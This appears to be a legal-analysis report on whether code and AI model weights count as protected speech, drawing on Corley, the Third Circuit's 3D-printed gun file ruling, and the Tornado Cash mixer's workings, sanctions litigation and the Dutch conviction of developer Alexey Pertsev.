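The law survived intermediate scrutiny because preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial government interest, and Corley had not suggested any way to publish the readable part of DeCSS without also giving everyone a working tool. The government could have punished only people who copied films, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had also explained why a court could restrict publication even though later users would cause the harm. He reasoned that once such a program is online, somebody will certainly use it, and every recipient can pass on perfect copies.

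Corley is still the leading precedent in New York, and therefore governed the free-speech ruling in Roman Storm's case.

### How much the functional-code rule protects

Martin and the judges in Corley's case adopted essentially the same rule, though only the Corley judges applied it. Under that rule, code can be expression, but the government may regulate what the code does if the law targets that function and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

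The slogan "code is speech" suggests stronger protection than this. Governments almost always object to a program because of what it does, so the milder test will usually apply, and a clear ban on distributing a dangerous tool has a good chance of passing it. The rule does protect people who write about the tool or argue that everyone should have it. A licensing scheme that gave officials unlimited discretion could be struck down if other courts found Fletcher's reasoning persuasive.

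Prosecutors who can use the rule from Mendelsohn's case do not have to pass any such test, because speech that is an integral part of a crime has no protection. But they must connect the defendant's words to a particular crime. They do not need to make that connection under a statute like the one in Corley's case, because publication is itself the offence.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. Its best-known file is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company fought the State Department for years over whether export controls covered the files, and settled in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, reports that after the settlement New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files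 to the state's residents, and the legislature then made distributing them a crime.

New Jersey makes it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a registered or licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed stopped offering free downloads in 2018 and mailed the files on USB drives for several months. It later resumed online distribution, but screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. It and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, also sued the state.

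On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against Defense Distributed. The company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), a filing in the Supreme Court, reproduces the opinion by Judge Cheryl Krause. She agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges cannot assume it does. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of code the law restricts communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use, so restrictions on it do not have to pass even intermediate scrutiny.

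Krause rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen without communicating anything to anyone. She also reasoned that an act isn't protected just because people could learn from it. Robbing a bank would be an effective way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a right to rob a bank. She found a closer parallel in aeronautical charts, which contain plenty of information, but which a court had earlier treated as products, like a compass, because pilots simply rely on them.

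Under her test, a judge considers the technical nature of the code, including whether it is source or object code, and how people use it. The judge also considers who is communicating with whom, the purpose of the code, and what it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not apply this test to the gun files, because the complaint did not explain which files the New Jersey law prohibited or what ideas they expressed, and the company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details. Everytown Law, whose lawyers had supported New Jersey in the case, presents the ruling in *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* as confirmation that states may restrict such files. The Second Amendment Foundation, on the losing side, said in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal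 was largely a matter of technicalities and perceived gaps in the record. The foundation has a point, since the court never decided whether the files are speech. But requiring publishers to prove that their code is expressive is a substantial change. A programmer in New Jersey has to show what her code expresses and to whom, while one in Ohio can rely on Martin's ruling that source code is speech.

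Krause also rejected Defense Distributed's argument that the law was too vague. The company said nobody can know what "may be used" to make a gun, because the same file may help one programmer and not another. She answered that the offence depends on what a file can do, whatever other uses it has, and that juries decide such technical questions all the time. A law against distributing certain AI models could use similar wording.

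The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 10 April 2026. In its filing, Defense Distributed said it planned to ask the Supreme Court whether code has First Amendment protection without file-by-file proof that it is expressive. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, Defense Distributed has since submitted its petition, and a refusal to hear the case would leave the Third Circuit's judgment in place without making it a national precedent. No decision on the petition has been found.

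### Are model weights speech?

No American court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights, and Krause did not mention them. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that technology companies' claims to protection for their code will depend on how expressive judges think the code is. Protection for weights looks hard to win on that basis.

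People don't write model weights, and someone who opens the file sees only billions of numbers. PGP's publishers could get around the export rules by printing its source code as a book, because programmers read source code. At a thousand numbers a page, a model with 70 billion weights would fill 70 million pages, and its publisher could not plausibly claim that they were meant to be read.

Even so, there is a serious argument for protecting the publication of weights. Researchers publish them so that other researchers can examine them, work out how the model represents language or facts, and test claims made in papers. That resembles the exchange between programmers in Junger's and Corley's cases. The judges in Corley's case said that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant, and they extended protection to object code, which most programmers cannot read comfortably either. Users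 also have an interest, because many of them write and do research with a model's help. Fletcher suggested in passing that restrictions on encryption might affect the constitutional rights of the people who would use it, as well as those of cryptographers, and someone defending the publication of weights could say the same about a model's users.

On the other side, object code is a translation of something a person wrote, so it still contains the programmer's ideas, whereas the ideas of the people who train a model are mostly in the training code, the choice of data and the accompanying paper. They could publish all of these without the weights. That scientists learn from studying weights is weak evidence that weights are speech, because scientists also learn from studying viruses and rocks. Most people who download weights want a working model. In Krause's terms, the communication is from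 a file to a machine, and its purpose is to perform a function. A model does produce text, which may be speech, but a printer also produces text, and that does not make the design of its motor speech.

Under Krause's test, the argument against First Amendment coverage of model weights is probably stronger. Martin's ruling does not settle the question, since it concerned source code. Corley's case leaves the most room for the view that weights are covered, because the judges asked only whether a person could get information from the code, and researchers do get information from weights.

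Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, the result might not change much. Suppose a law banned publishing the weights of any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. The limit would apply whatever opinions the model expressed, so a judge would probably use intermediate scrutiny, as in Corley's case. Preventing the spread of a dangerous capability would count as a substantial interest, and nobody can publish weights for study without also publishing a working model. The government would have the most trouble meeting Martin's demand for proof of real harm, because it would need evidence that models above the limit are dangerous and that a FLOP count is a reasonable way to identify them. A publisher could reply that the law catches large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones.

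Two kinds of law would be much easier to challenge. A ban on the weights of models that criticise the government would target expression, so the strictest test would apply. A law requiring everyone to get a licence before publishing weights, with no deadlines or criteria for officials to follow, would repeat the faults that Fletcher found in the export rules. In either case, the publisher would first have to persuade a judge that weights are expression.

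### Publishing training code, publishing weights and training a model

A group that carries out prohibited training might publish its training code, run the training, and publish the resulting weights. Speech law treats these three acts differently.

Training code has the best claim to protection. People write it, other programmers read it, and researchers often release it alongside their papers. A law that banned it would also have trouble with intermediate scrutiny, because it would burden a great deal of lawful work. Much of the code that trains an enormous model also trains small, lawful ones, and the difference is largely in how much hardware people run it on. That problem did not arise with DeCSS, which was only for breaking the encryption on DVDs. The protection weakens when a developer adapts the code for a particular prohibited run and helps the participants get it working. He would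 then be in much the same position as Mendelsohn and Bentsen, who gave demonstrations and telephone support. Software written to hide a run from inspectors would look even worse, as SOAP's erase function did.

It is unclear how courts would treat publishing weights. If a legislature made publication a crime in its own right, as New Jersey did with gun files, prosecutors could charge people who had no part in the training. The injunction against Corley suggests courts might even uphold a ban on knowingly linking to copies in order to spread them, although his case was civil and a criminal court could be more cautious.

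Running the training is conduct, and speech law would give the participants very little help. The judges in Corley's case took it as settled that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's communication with the computer itself. A participant's best argument would be that training creates knowledge, since the Supreme Court remarked in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". In the gun case, Krause treated that line as a comment that had not decided anything. A chemist who makes nerve gas to study it also creates knowledge, but the government can still prosecute him for making it.

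The participants would also have to message each other to recruit people and assign work to their computers. Those messages would be speech, but prosecutors could call them an integral part of the crime and use them as evidence of a conspiracy. Participants would still be free to argue in public that the limit on training is wrong. The trial judge in Mendelsohn's case drew the same distinction when he noted that the two men had not been complaining about the unfairness of the gambling laws.

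## How Tornado Cash worked, and the court ruling on its sanctions

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose currency is Ether (ETH). The developers Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov launched it in August 2019, according to *Tornado Cash the developer as co-perpetrator of money laundering*, a commentary by the Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten. Unlike PGP, which ran on each user's own computer, Tornado Cash had all its users send their money to the same few smart contracts, which the founders had put on the blockchain. Those contracts soon ran without anyone's help, but people still had to run the website and other parts around them.

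### One deposit and one withdrawal

Suppose Alice keeps 100 ETH at an address that people know is hers. She can break the public trail by depositing the money in Tornado Cash's 100 ETH pool, a smart contract that accepts only deposits of exactly that size, and later withdrawing it to a new address.

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that sued the Treasury over the sanctions, explains the steps. Alice's computer generates a long random number, called the deposit note, which she keeps private. It then calculates a hash of the note, a code that is easy to compute from the note but practically impossible to reverse. Alice sends the pool her 100 ETH and the hash, and the pool adds the hash to a public list.

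To withdraw, Alice splits the note into two halves, which Coin Center calls the "secret" and the "lock". She sends the pool a hash of the lock alone and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Her proof shows that she knows a secret and a lock that together produce one of the hashes on the list, and that the hash she just sent comes from the same lock. If the proof is valid, the pool pays 100 ETH to her new address. Observers know that one of the depositors has withdrawn, but the proof does not show which one.

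The hash of the lock stops Alice from withdrawing twice. The pool also keeps a public list of these hashes, and a second attempt with the same note would produce a hash already on the list.

Anyone who gets hold of the note can take the money, and if Alice loses it, no operator can restore her access. She can also choose to give up her privacy by using the developers' compliance tool, which turns the note into a report linking her deposit to her withdrawal. She could show this report to a bank that asked where her money came from.

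The fixed amounts keep deposits from standing out. *zkMixer* (2025), a paper proposing a mixer with money-laundering controls, gives the example of a single deposit of 0.123 ETH. If 0.123 ETH were later withdrawn, anyone could tell who had deposited it.

Coin Center also claims that users withdraw the specific tokens they deposited and never give up control of them. This is hard to take literally, since the pool holds all the Ether together and one unit is like any other. But it is true that only someone with a valid note can take money out, and that no person can divert it or refuse to pay. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, the appeals ruling on the sanctions, Willett (2024) likewise found that nobody controls the Ether in the pools.

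### Why more deposits mean more privacy

If Alice were the only person using the pool, the proof would hide nothing, because the money could only be hers. *Tutela* (2022), a paper on a tool for checking how private a user's transactions are, gives an example in which three people have each deposited 1 ETH when someone makes a withdrawal. Any of the three could have made it, so an observer has a one in three chance of guessing right. With a thousand depositors, the chance would be one in a thousand. Researchers call the group of possible depositors the anonymity set.

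Now suppose the observer works out that one of the three depositors made a different withdrawal. Only two depositors could then have made the first withdrawal, so the chance of a correct guess rises to one in two. One user's carelessness therefore reduces everyone else's privacy. For the same reason, every lawful deposit helps to hide stolen funds, which makes it hard to describe the pool as serving honest users and thieves separately.

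Many users were careless. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) lists several giveaways, such as sending coins directly between the deposit and withdrawal addresses, or using the same pair of addresses in several pools with matching totals. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on mixers, such patterns shrank the anonymity set by about 27 per cent across the Ethereum pools studied, which raised the chance of a correct guess by about 38 per cent.

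Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, studied copies of the mixer on three blockchains. They used reused addresses and linked transactions to trace between 5.1 and 12.6 per cent of withdrawals to their deposits. They then added a rule that matches withdrawals to deposits on a first-in, first-out basis, and linked more than $2.3 billion in total. This rule is a guess about how people behave, so the $2.3 billion figure is less certain than the first result.

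### Relayers and fees

Alice's new address is empty, so she can't use it to pay the fee, called gas, that Ethereum charges for every transaction. If she sent Ether from her old address to cover the fee, she would create the link she was trying to avoid.

A relayer solves this by submitting the withdrawal for her, paying the gas, and deducting its costs and a fee from the amount withdrawn. To use exaggerated round numbers, if gas cost 1 ETH and the relayer charged 2 ETH, Alice's new address would receive 97 ETH. The relayer cannot steal the 97 ETH, because the pool pays it only to the address she chose. Using a relayer is optional, and some users do without one.

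The developers later added a registry of relayers. To join, a relayer had to lock up a certain amount of TORN, a tradable cryptocurrency that the project issued. The registry charged relayers a fee on most withdrawals they processed and paid it to people who had locked up TORN to vote on the project's affairs. Those voters formed a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions through token votes recorded on a blockchain.

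### Who controlled each part

Both prosecutions turn on the division of control in this table.

| Part | What it did | Who controlled it at first | Who controlled it by August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pool contracts | Held deposits, checked proofs and paid withdrawals | The developers, who could replace the code that checked proofs | Nobody, from May 2020 |
| Website | Gave users an easy way to reach the pools | The founders | The founders, according to US prosecutors |
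| Relayers | Submitted withdrawals and paid the gas, for a fee | Whoever ran each relayer | Whoever ran each relayer, but those in the registry had to lock up TORN |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers and collected a fee from them | The developers, who wrote it | TORN holders, by vote |
| TORN token | Gave holders a vote and, if they locked it up, a share of relayer fees | The project, which issued it after the pools became immutable | Whoever held it, including the founders |
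| Governance (the DAO) | Voted on the registry and other optional features, but could not change the pools | The developers, until December 2020 | TORN holders who had locked up their tokens, including the founders |

The main pools initially had an "operator", an address that could replace the code that checked proofs. Whoever controlled it could, in principle, have made a pool accept false proofs and pay out other people's money. The developers held what they called a trusted setup ceremony, in which more than 1,100 people contributed random inputs to the numbers on which the proofs depend, so that nobody could forge a proof unless all of them had colluded. The developers installed the result and, in May 2020, gave up their power over the pools' code by transferring the operator role to an address for which no key exists.

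Coin Center's list of the sanctioned contracts includes 20 immutable pools. Twelve had lost their operator in this way, and eight never had one. Another ten old or obscure contracts still had an operator, but hardly anyone used them, so it is fair to call the pools people mainly used immutable.

The US indictment alleges that the founders did control the website and pay for its hosting throughout (Crowell & Moring, *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control*). DLA Piper (2023) notes that one of these payments came from an affiliated company's New York bank account, which helped prosecutors bring the case in Manhattan.

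Coin Center calls the relayers independent operators, while Moneyness (2024), a blog about money, argues that the founders kept control of the relayer service and profited from it. Both are partly right. The founders did not need to run any of the relayers' machines, but their tokens gave them a say in the registry's rules, which affected who could join and who got the fees.

The founders had a large say in the DAO. Peters & Peters' *If Craig Davide made court cases* (2024), a law firm's summary of the judgment against Pertsev, reports that the Dutch court found they had kept 30 per cent of the voting rights. That is less than a majority, but Willett observed that most TORN holders never locked up their tokens, which they had to do to vote, so the founders may have had more influence than their share suggests.

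### The Treasury's sanctions

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked persons. The listing covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Americans could no longer deal in its property without a licence. OFAC later clarified that they could still interact with the open-source code as long as they didn't use it to move money.

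The Treasury based the sanctions on an executive order against anyone who had "materially assisted" serious foreign hacking. The order did not require the Treasury to show that anyone at Tornado Cash wanted to help the hackers, which a prosecutor might have to show.

The most important hackers were the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government. In March 2022 it robbed the Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between blockchains for the online game Axie Infinity. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that the group had put more than $455 million of the proceeds through Tornado Cash, and that thieves had also used it for at least $96 million from a robbery in June and $7.8 million from another in August. The Treasury attributed only the first sum to Lazarus at the time, but a year later it attributed all three.

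The Treasury also claimed that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. That figure probably counts nearly everything that passed through the mixer, including lawful deposits. Later official estimates were much lower. The Dutch court that convicted Pertsev put the laundered total at $2.2 billion, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). US prosecutors in Storm's case put it at more than $1 billion, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025).

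After the Ronin theft, the founders added a screening service to the website to keep out sanctioned addresses. The Treasury later said in *Treasury Designates Roman Semenov, Co-Founder of Sanctioned Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2023) that the founders knew the screening would be easy to evade. It could not stop anyone who bypassed the website and sent money straight to the pools, and a thief could also move the coins to a new address first.

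In November 2022, OFAC replaced the listing with a new one that added support for North Korea as a second ground. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022) described Tornado Cash as an "entity" that provided mixing services through smart contracts. OFAC said in guidance quoted in WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated 'Tornado Cash person'* that it had not sanctioned the individual founders, developers, DAO members or users.

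The new listing added 53 addresses, and some look like mistakes. Coin Center found nothing at 26 of them on Ethereum, the blockchain OFAC had specified. It thinks OFAC meant contracts on other networks, including 19 on a test network where the tokens are worthless. Coin Center opposed the sanctions, but anyone can check whether an Ethereum address is empty.

OFAC could make the service harder to reach but could not stop it. The law firm Freshfields pointed out that by the time of the second listing, the website was down but the contracts were still running. In August 2023 OFAC also sanctioned Semenov personally, on the same day that American prosecutors announced charges against him and Storm.

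### *Van Loon v. Treasury*

Six users of Tornado Cash sued. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency dealings to his home address.

The Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the immutable pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. Judge Robert Pitman, in Texas, rejected all three arguments in 2023. He found that the DAO had an interest in the contracts because it made money from the mixing and relaying services. Skadden's *Court Victory for Treasury and Indictment* (2023) placed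 his decision in a long line of cases in which judges had deferred to OFAC.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. On 26 November, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed Pitman's decision. Willett, writing for the panel, held that the immutable pools were not "property", so OFAC had no power to block them.

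He starts from the ordinary meaning of "property" as something a person can own. An owner has at least some control over it, usually including the right to keep other people out. After the 2020 ceremony nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

The Treasury answered that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Pitman had accepted this and compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to the public that a customer accepts by putting in a coin. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, whereas Tornado Cash could not shut down the pools. He added that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools had only software on the other side. He held that the pools were not a service either,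 because a service involves human effort, and called them tools used in providing one.

The Treasury's argument about profit was harder to dismiss. It said that Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools because it made money from them, much as an inventor has an interest in a patent. Willett answered that any fees came from the relayer registry, which the DAO could change, and that the pools themselves paid their creators nothing. That is accurate about the code, but without the pools there would have been no withdrawals for relayers to process and no fees for TORN holders. This does not defeat his conclusion, because people often profit from things they do not own.

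Willett acknowledged that his reading left OFAC unable to sanction some harmful technology, and said that only Congress could change a law written before the modern internet.

### The delisting

Willett had sent the case back to Pitman with instructions to rule for the users. On 21 March 2025, before Pitman could do so, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told him in its *Notice* (2025) that "this matter is now moot", meaning that he had nothing left to decide.

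According to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), the Treasury said it had "exercised our discretion" in view of new legal and policy issues. It did not say that the ruling had forced it to lift the sanctions. The users objected that the Treasury could list Tornado Cash again, and Pitman agreed. Keely (2025), in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, reported that in late April he declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

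DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that the Treasury also removed the website from the sanctions list, which Willett had not required because he ruled only on the immutable pools. Semenov stayed on the list.

### What the ruling did not decide

Willett ruled only on whether the pools were property. He took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction, or whether it had an "interest" in the pools. He did say that some contracts can be owned, because developers can disconnect the ones they still control. The Treasury could therefore argue in another case that it may block a contract like the relayer registry. The users had dropped their constitutional claims on appeal, so the ruling does not settle whether code is speech.

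He also did not decide whether the founders had committed crimes, and mentioned Pertsev's arrest and the charges against Storm and Semenov only as background. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024), written by lawyers, points out that the authorities can still pursue the people involved in a technology that they cannot sanction. A founder could be guilty without owning the contracts, depending on what he did and what he knew about the people using them.

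The ruling does not bind courts in New York or the Netherlands, but it helps the founders on one point. If nobody could stop a withdrawal from the pools after May 2020, the founders could not have stopped the Lazarus Group's withdrawals. Prosecutors can accept this and still point to the website, the relayer registry and the fees. They could also use Willett's description of the pools as tools for providing a service to argue that the founders provided that service.

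## The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Dutch investigators opened an inquiry into Tornado Cash on 21 July 2022, after news reports and complaints that thieves were using it to hide stolen cryptocurrency. They studied its page on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and identified Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living in Amstelveen, near Amsterdam, as one of the project's three main contributors. The authorities arrested him on 10 August, two days after the American sanctions.

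Pertsev stayed in jail until April 2023 and then awaited trial under house arrest, according to The Next Web's *Tornado Cash dev Alexey Pertsev gets 5 years prison time for money laundering* (2024). On 14 May 2024, three judges in 's-Hertogenbosch found him guilty of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In their judgment (Court of East Brabant, 2024), which circulates in an unofficial English translation, the judges treated his co-founders, Storm and Semenov, as co-perpetrators, although neither was on trial in the Netherlands.

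### The charge, the sum and the sentence

The charge covered the period from 9 July 2019, a few weeks before Tornado Cash launched, to the day of the arrest. It concerned 535,809 ETH, worth about $1.217 billion, that thieves had taken in 36 hacks. About a third of it, 175,100 ETH, came from the Ronin bridge hack.

Many reports give a larger sum. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026), for example, says the court convicted Pertsev of laundering $2.2 billion. That was the judges' estimate of all the criminal Ether that had gone through the mixer, almost 30 per cent of all the Ether deposited. The charge included only hacks that were public knowledge and had netted more than $5 million. The conviction is for the smaller sum, though the judges mentioned the larger one when they explained the sentence.

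Prosecutors had asked for 64 months, and the court deducted the time he had already spent in detention. It also confiscated assets worth just under €2 million, which it found he had obtained entirely through the crime:

- about €1.03 million in an account at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange
- about €212,000 in Tether, a token that tracks the dollar
- 388,359 TORN, worth about €629,000
- about €36,000 in a Swiss bank account
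- a Porsche worth about €75,000

The judges declined to confiscate another €160,000 or so of cryptocurrency because they saw no link between it and the crime, but it stayed frozen under a separate seizure order.

### How the program's acts became the founders' acts

The Dutch money laundering offence has two branches. One covers acquiring, possessing, transferring, converting or using the proceeds of crime, and presupposes some actual control over them. The other covers concealing or disguising where the proceeds came from, where they went or who owns them. The judges found in the law's legislative history that a person can do this without control. For instance, a forger who writes a false ownership history for a stolen painting hides its origin without touching it.

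Prosecutors charged Pertsev only under the first branch. The judges accepted that Tornado Cash was non-custodial, meaning it never controlled users' coins, but held that this made no difference under that branch.

The defence argued that the users had done the concealing by choosing to put stolen money into a neutral privacy tool. The judges disagreed. They reasoned that the pools broke the link between a deposit and a withdrawal, so when the deposit was stolen, Tornado Cash itself laundered the money. The thief could also be guilty, since different people can launder the same money in different ways.

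The judges then had to decide whether Pertsev was responsible for what the program did. He admitted that he and the team had written the code for the pools, the website and the relayer software. The judges also found that the three founders had launched the service, managed it through their company, and spoken for it in public. The founders had therefore done everything on the list, from writing code to profiting from it. The judges concluded that the program worked as its makers had designed it and that the makers were responsible for what it did, so Pertsev was a perpetrator of the laundering.

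Handing control to the DAO in December 2020 did not change this. Token holders could not alter the pools, so the founders' design still determined how the mixing worked. The judges also doubted that the founders had really given up control. The founders and a couple of investors together held 30 per cent of the votes, which counted for more because few people voted. The team discouraged voting by not announcing new proposals on public channels, and it made at least one change without asking the community. The tokens also gave Pertsev a financial interest in other people's use of the mixer.

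The remaining elements were fairly easy to establish. The three men were co-perpetrators because they had worked together closely and deliberately, and laundering the proceeds of 36 hacks over more than two years amounted to a habit.

### Intent without a wish to help criminals

Pertsev said he had never meant to break the law or help criminals, and the judges found that the founders' goal from the start had been to build the best possible privacy solution. The judges could convict him without rejecting his statement because conditional intent was enough. Prosecutors only had to show that he had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the Ether came from crime.

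The judges first asked whether the chance was considerable. They said it was common knowledge that criminals used mixers, and cited a 2014 report by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The Dutch agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions had listed mixer use as a warning sign in 2017. Actual use then confirmed this, as the 30 per cent estimate showed.

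Next, they asked whether Pertsev knew about it. He belonged to chat groups that discussed the hacks and the arrival of stolen Ether in the pools. In one conversation, the three founders showed that they knew about the Ronin robbery before the thieves began to move the stolen Ether through Tornado Cash on 5 April 2022. His phone contained requests for help from police forces and private parties trying to trace stolen funds. He also admitted reading articles about criminal deposits.

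Finally, the judges had to decide whether he had accepted the chance, which they inferred from his conduct. The founders offered a pool for deposits of 100 ETH, which suited people with large sums to hide and received most of the Ether named in the charge. Their website did not ask users who they were. Pertsev was the most active developer of the relayer software, and the thieves in at least two of the hacks had used relayers. He kept improving the service until the day of his arrest.

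The defence pointed to several facts as proof that Pertsev had not accepted criminal use. Such facts can lead to an acquittal, as they did for the man who lent out his bank card, but the judges found none of these convincing. The compliance tool let honest users prove where their money came from, but a thief could choose not to use it. Pertsev also admitted he had known in advance that hackers would get around the website's screening service.

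The founders had also taken legal advice. Pertsev said the advice was that Tornado Cash did not fall under the rules of FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that oversees money transmitters, and that they did not have to build in compliance measures. The judges considered this irrelevant, because a person who has no duty to check his customers still may not launder money. They were right about that, but the advice was some evidence that he believed he was acting lawfully. The advice would have mattered more under the American charging policy that Galeotti described, which requires knowledge of the specific licensing rule. Finally, the defence argued that Pertsev had worked openly under his own name. The judges replied that acting publicly on an ideology does not put anyone above the law.

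### Why immutability counted against him

Pertsev's main technical defence was that nobody, including him, could stop the pools. The judges accepted this but used it against him. As translated in heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*, they wrote that the pools' properties were "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers". They reasoned that he should have built in the means to fight abuse if he had wanted them.

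The judges would not let a person plead helplessness when he had foreseen the harm and then deliberately made himself unable to prevent it, just as a drunk driver cannot defend himself by saying that he was too drunk to brake in time. They listed the ceremony of May 2020, in which the founders gave up their power over the pools, among the steps that had made Tornado Cash more attractive to criminals.

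That is a little one-sided, because the same power would have let its holder steal the deposits, which gave the founders a good reason to give it up that had nothing to do with criminals. But this does not fully answer the court. The founders could have added some form of screening before they locked the code, or kept the pools changeable and accepted that users would have to trust them. Instead, they chose a design that protected depositors from everyone, including the police, knowing that some depositors were likely to be criminals.

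The judges also said that after May 2020 Pertsev could have stopped promoting the mixer, drawn attention to its misuse, or told the authorities about the stolen deposits. Instead, the founders drafted a standard reply telling victims and investigators that they could not help.

In *Van Loon*, the same lack of control decided the case against the government, because the American judges asked only whether anyone owned the pools. The Dutch judges asked who was responsible for what the pools did, so it mattered how the pools had come to be beyond anyone's control. In DL News' *Alexey Pertsev's lawyer says 'decentralised nature' of Tornado Cash should reverse his conviction*, De Boer, Pertsev's appeal lawyer, welcomed the American decision, saying it highlighted the mixer's lawful uses. The decision may help her on that point, but it does little to undermine a conviction that never depended on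 control.

Pertsev's lawyers also made an argument that would have ended the case before the court considered the evidence. Under Dutch law, intermediaries that transmit or store other people's data could not be prosecuted if they obeyed an order to make criminal data inaccessible. The defence said prosecutors therefore had to issue such an order before charging him. The judges answered that the rule was for communication services and was meant to protect free expression by keeping hosts from censoring their users in advance. They held that Pertsev did not provide such a service, and that it was unclear what data he could have removed.

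### Criticism of the judgment

Judith de Boer criticized the verdict on the website of her firm, Hertoghs Advocaten, two days after it was issued and before she took on the appeal. She objected that the judges had treated a computer system as capable of committing a crime. A car does not cause an accident by itself, she wrote, and Tornado Cash does nothing until a person deposits money. She also argued that co-perpetration requires close collaboration, and that the founders had had no contact with the thieves.

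The wording of the judgment is open to the first complaint, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that wording. Someone who fills a vending machine with illegal drugs is selling drugs, even though the buyer operates the machine and the machine hands them over. Likewise, the founders could be said to have concealed the origin of stolen money through an automatic system. The comparison is weaker for the period after May 2020, when nobody could switch off the pools. The judges found that the three founders collaborated with one another, so they didn't need to find any collaboration with the thieves.

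Her point about timing is harder to answer. Most of the evidence that Pertsev knew about particular thefts dates from after he had written the pools, and by the time the stolen Ether arrived he couldn't stop it. For the early period, the judges relied on the general reputation of mixers, which de Boer doubts was common knowledge in 2019. The judges also did not set out, for each theft, what he knew and what he did next. The best reply is that he kept working. The relayer registry went live in February 2022, after the founders had read about many thefts, and two months later they knew about the Ronin theft when the money from it started to come in. An appeal court that accepted de Boer's criticism could still convict him for a shorter period and a smaller sum.

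The judgment also leaves it unclear how a founder could have ended his liability. The judges held it against Pertsev that he never distanced himself from the project, which suggests that leaving would have helped him. But they based his responsibility for the pools on their design, which he could not undo by leaving. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (DeFi Education Fund, 2026) describes a conference where de Boer asked whether someone should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with code that he cannot change. Perhaps a founder who left early would no longer have been accepting the risk of later thefts, but the judges did not say so.

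Advocacy groups worry more about other developers. *Expert Report of Coin Center and DeFi Education Fund* (Tuminelli, Pieper and Van Valkenburgh, 2025), which the defence commissioned for the appeal, points out that nobody prosecutes carmakers when drivers use their cars as weapons. It also argues that, under the court's theory, a video game developer could face charges if he kept paying for the game's hosting after learning that a player had paid with stolen funds.

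A game developer probably would not be guilty of the Dutch offence, which consists of hiding where criminal money came from. That was what Tornado Cash was for, whereas a game has other purposes and a criminal's use of it is incidental. PGP would not have fitted the offence either, since it hid the contents of messages. The judges also had evidence that close to a third of the Ether was criminal. But the groups are right that developers of financial privacy tools have little guidance. The judges did not say how much criminal use is too much, or what barrier would have been good enough. They dismissed the screening service because thieves could evade it, which is true of most screening.

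Axios' *Tornado Cash developer convicted in The Netherlands* (2024) quotes a judge as saying from the bench that Tornado Cash was by nature "a tool intended for criminals". That is difficult to defend, because the court itself estimated that about 70 per cent of the Ether had no known criminal origin, although the judges noted that some of it might have come from crimes other than hacking. The conviction does not depend on this claim, because conditional intent requires much less.

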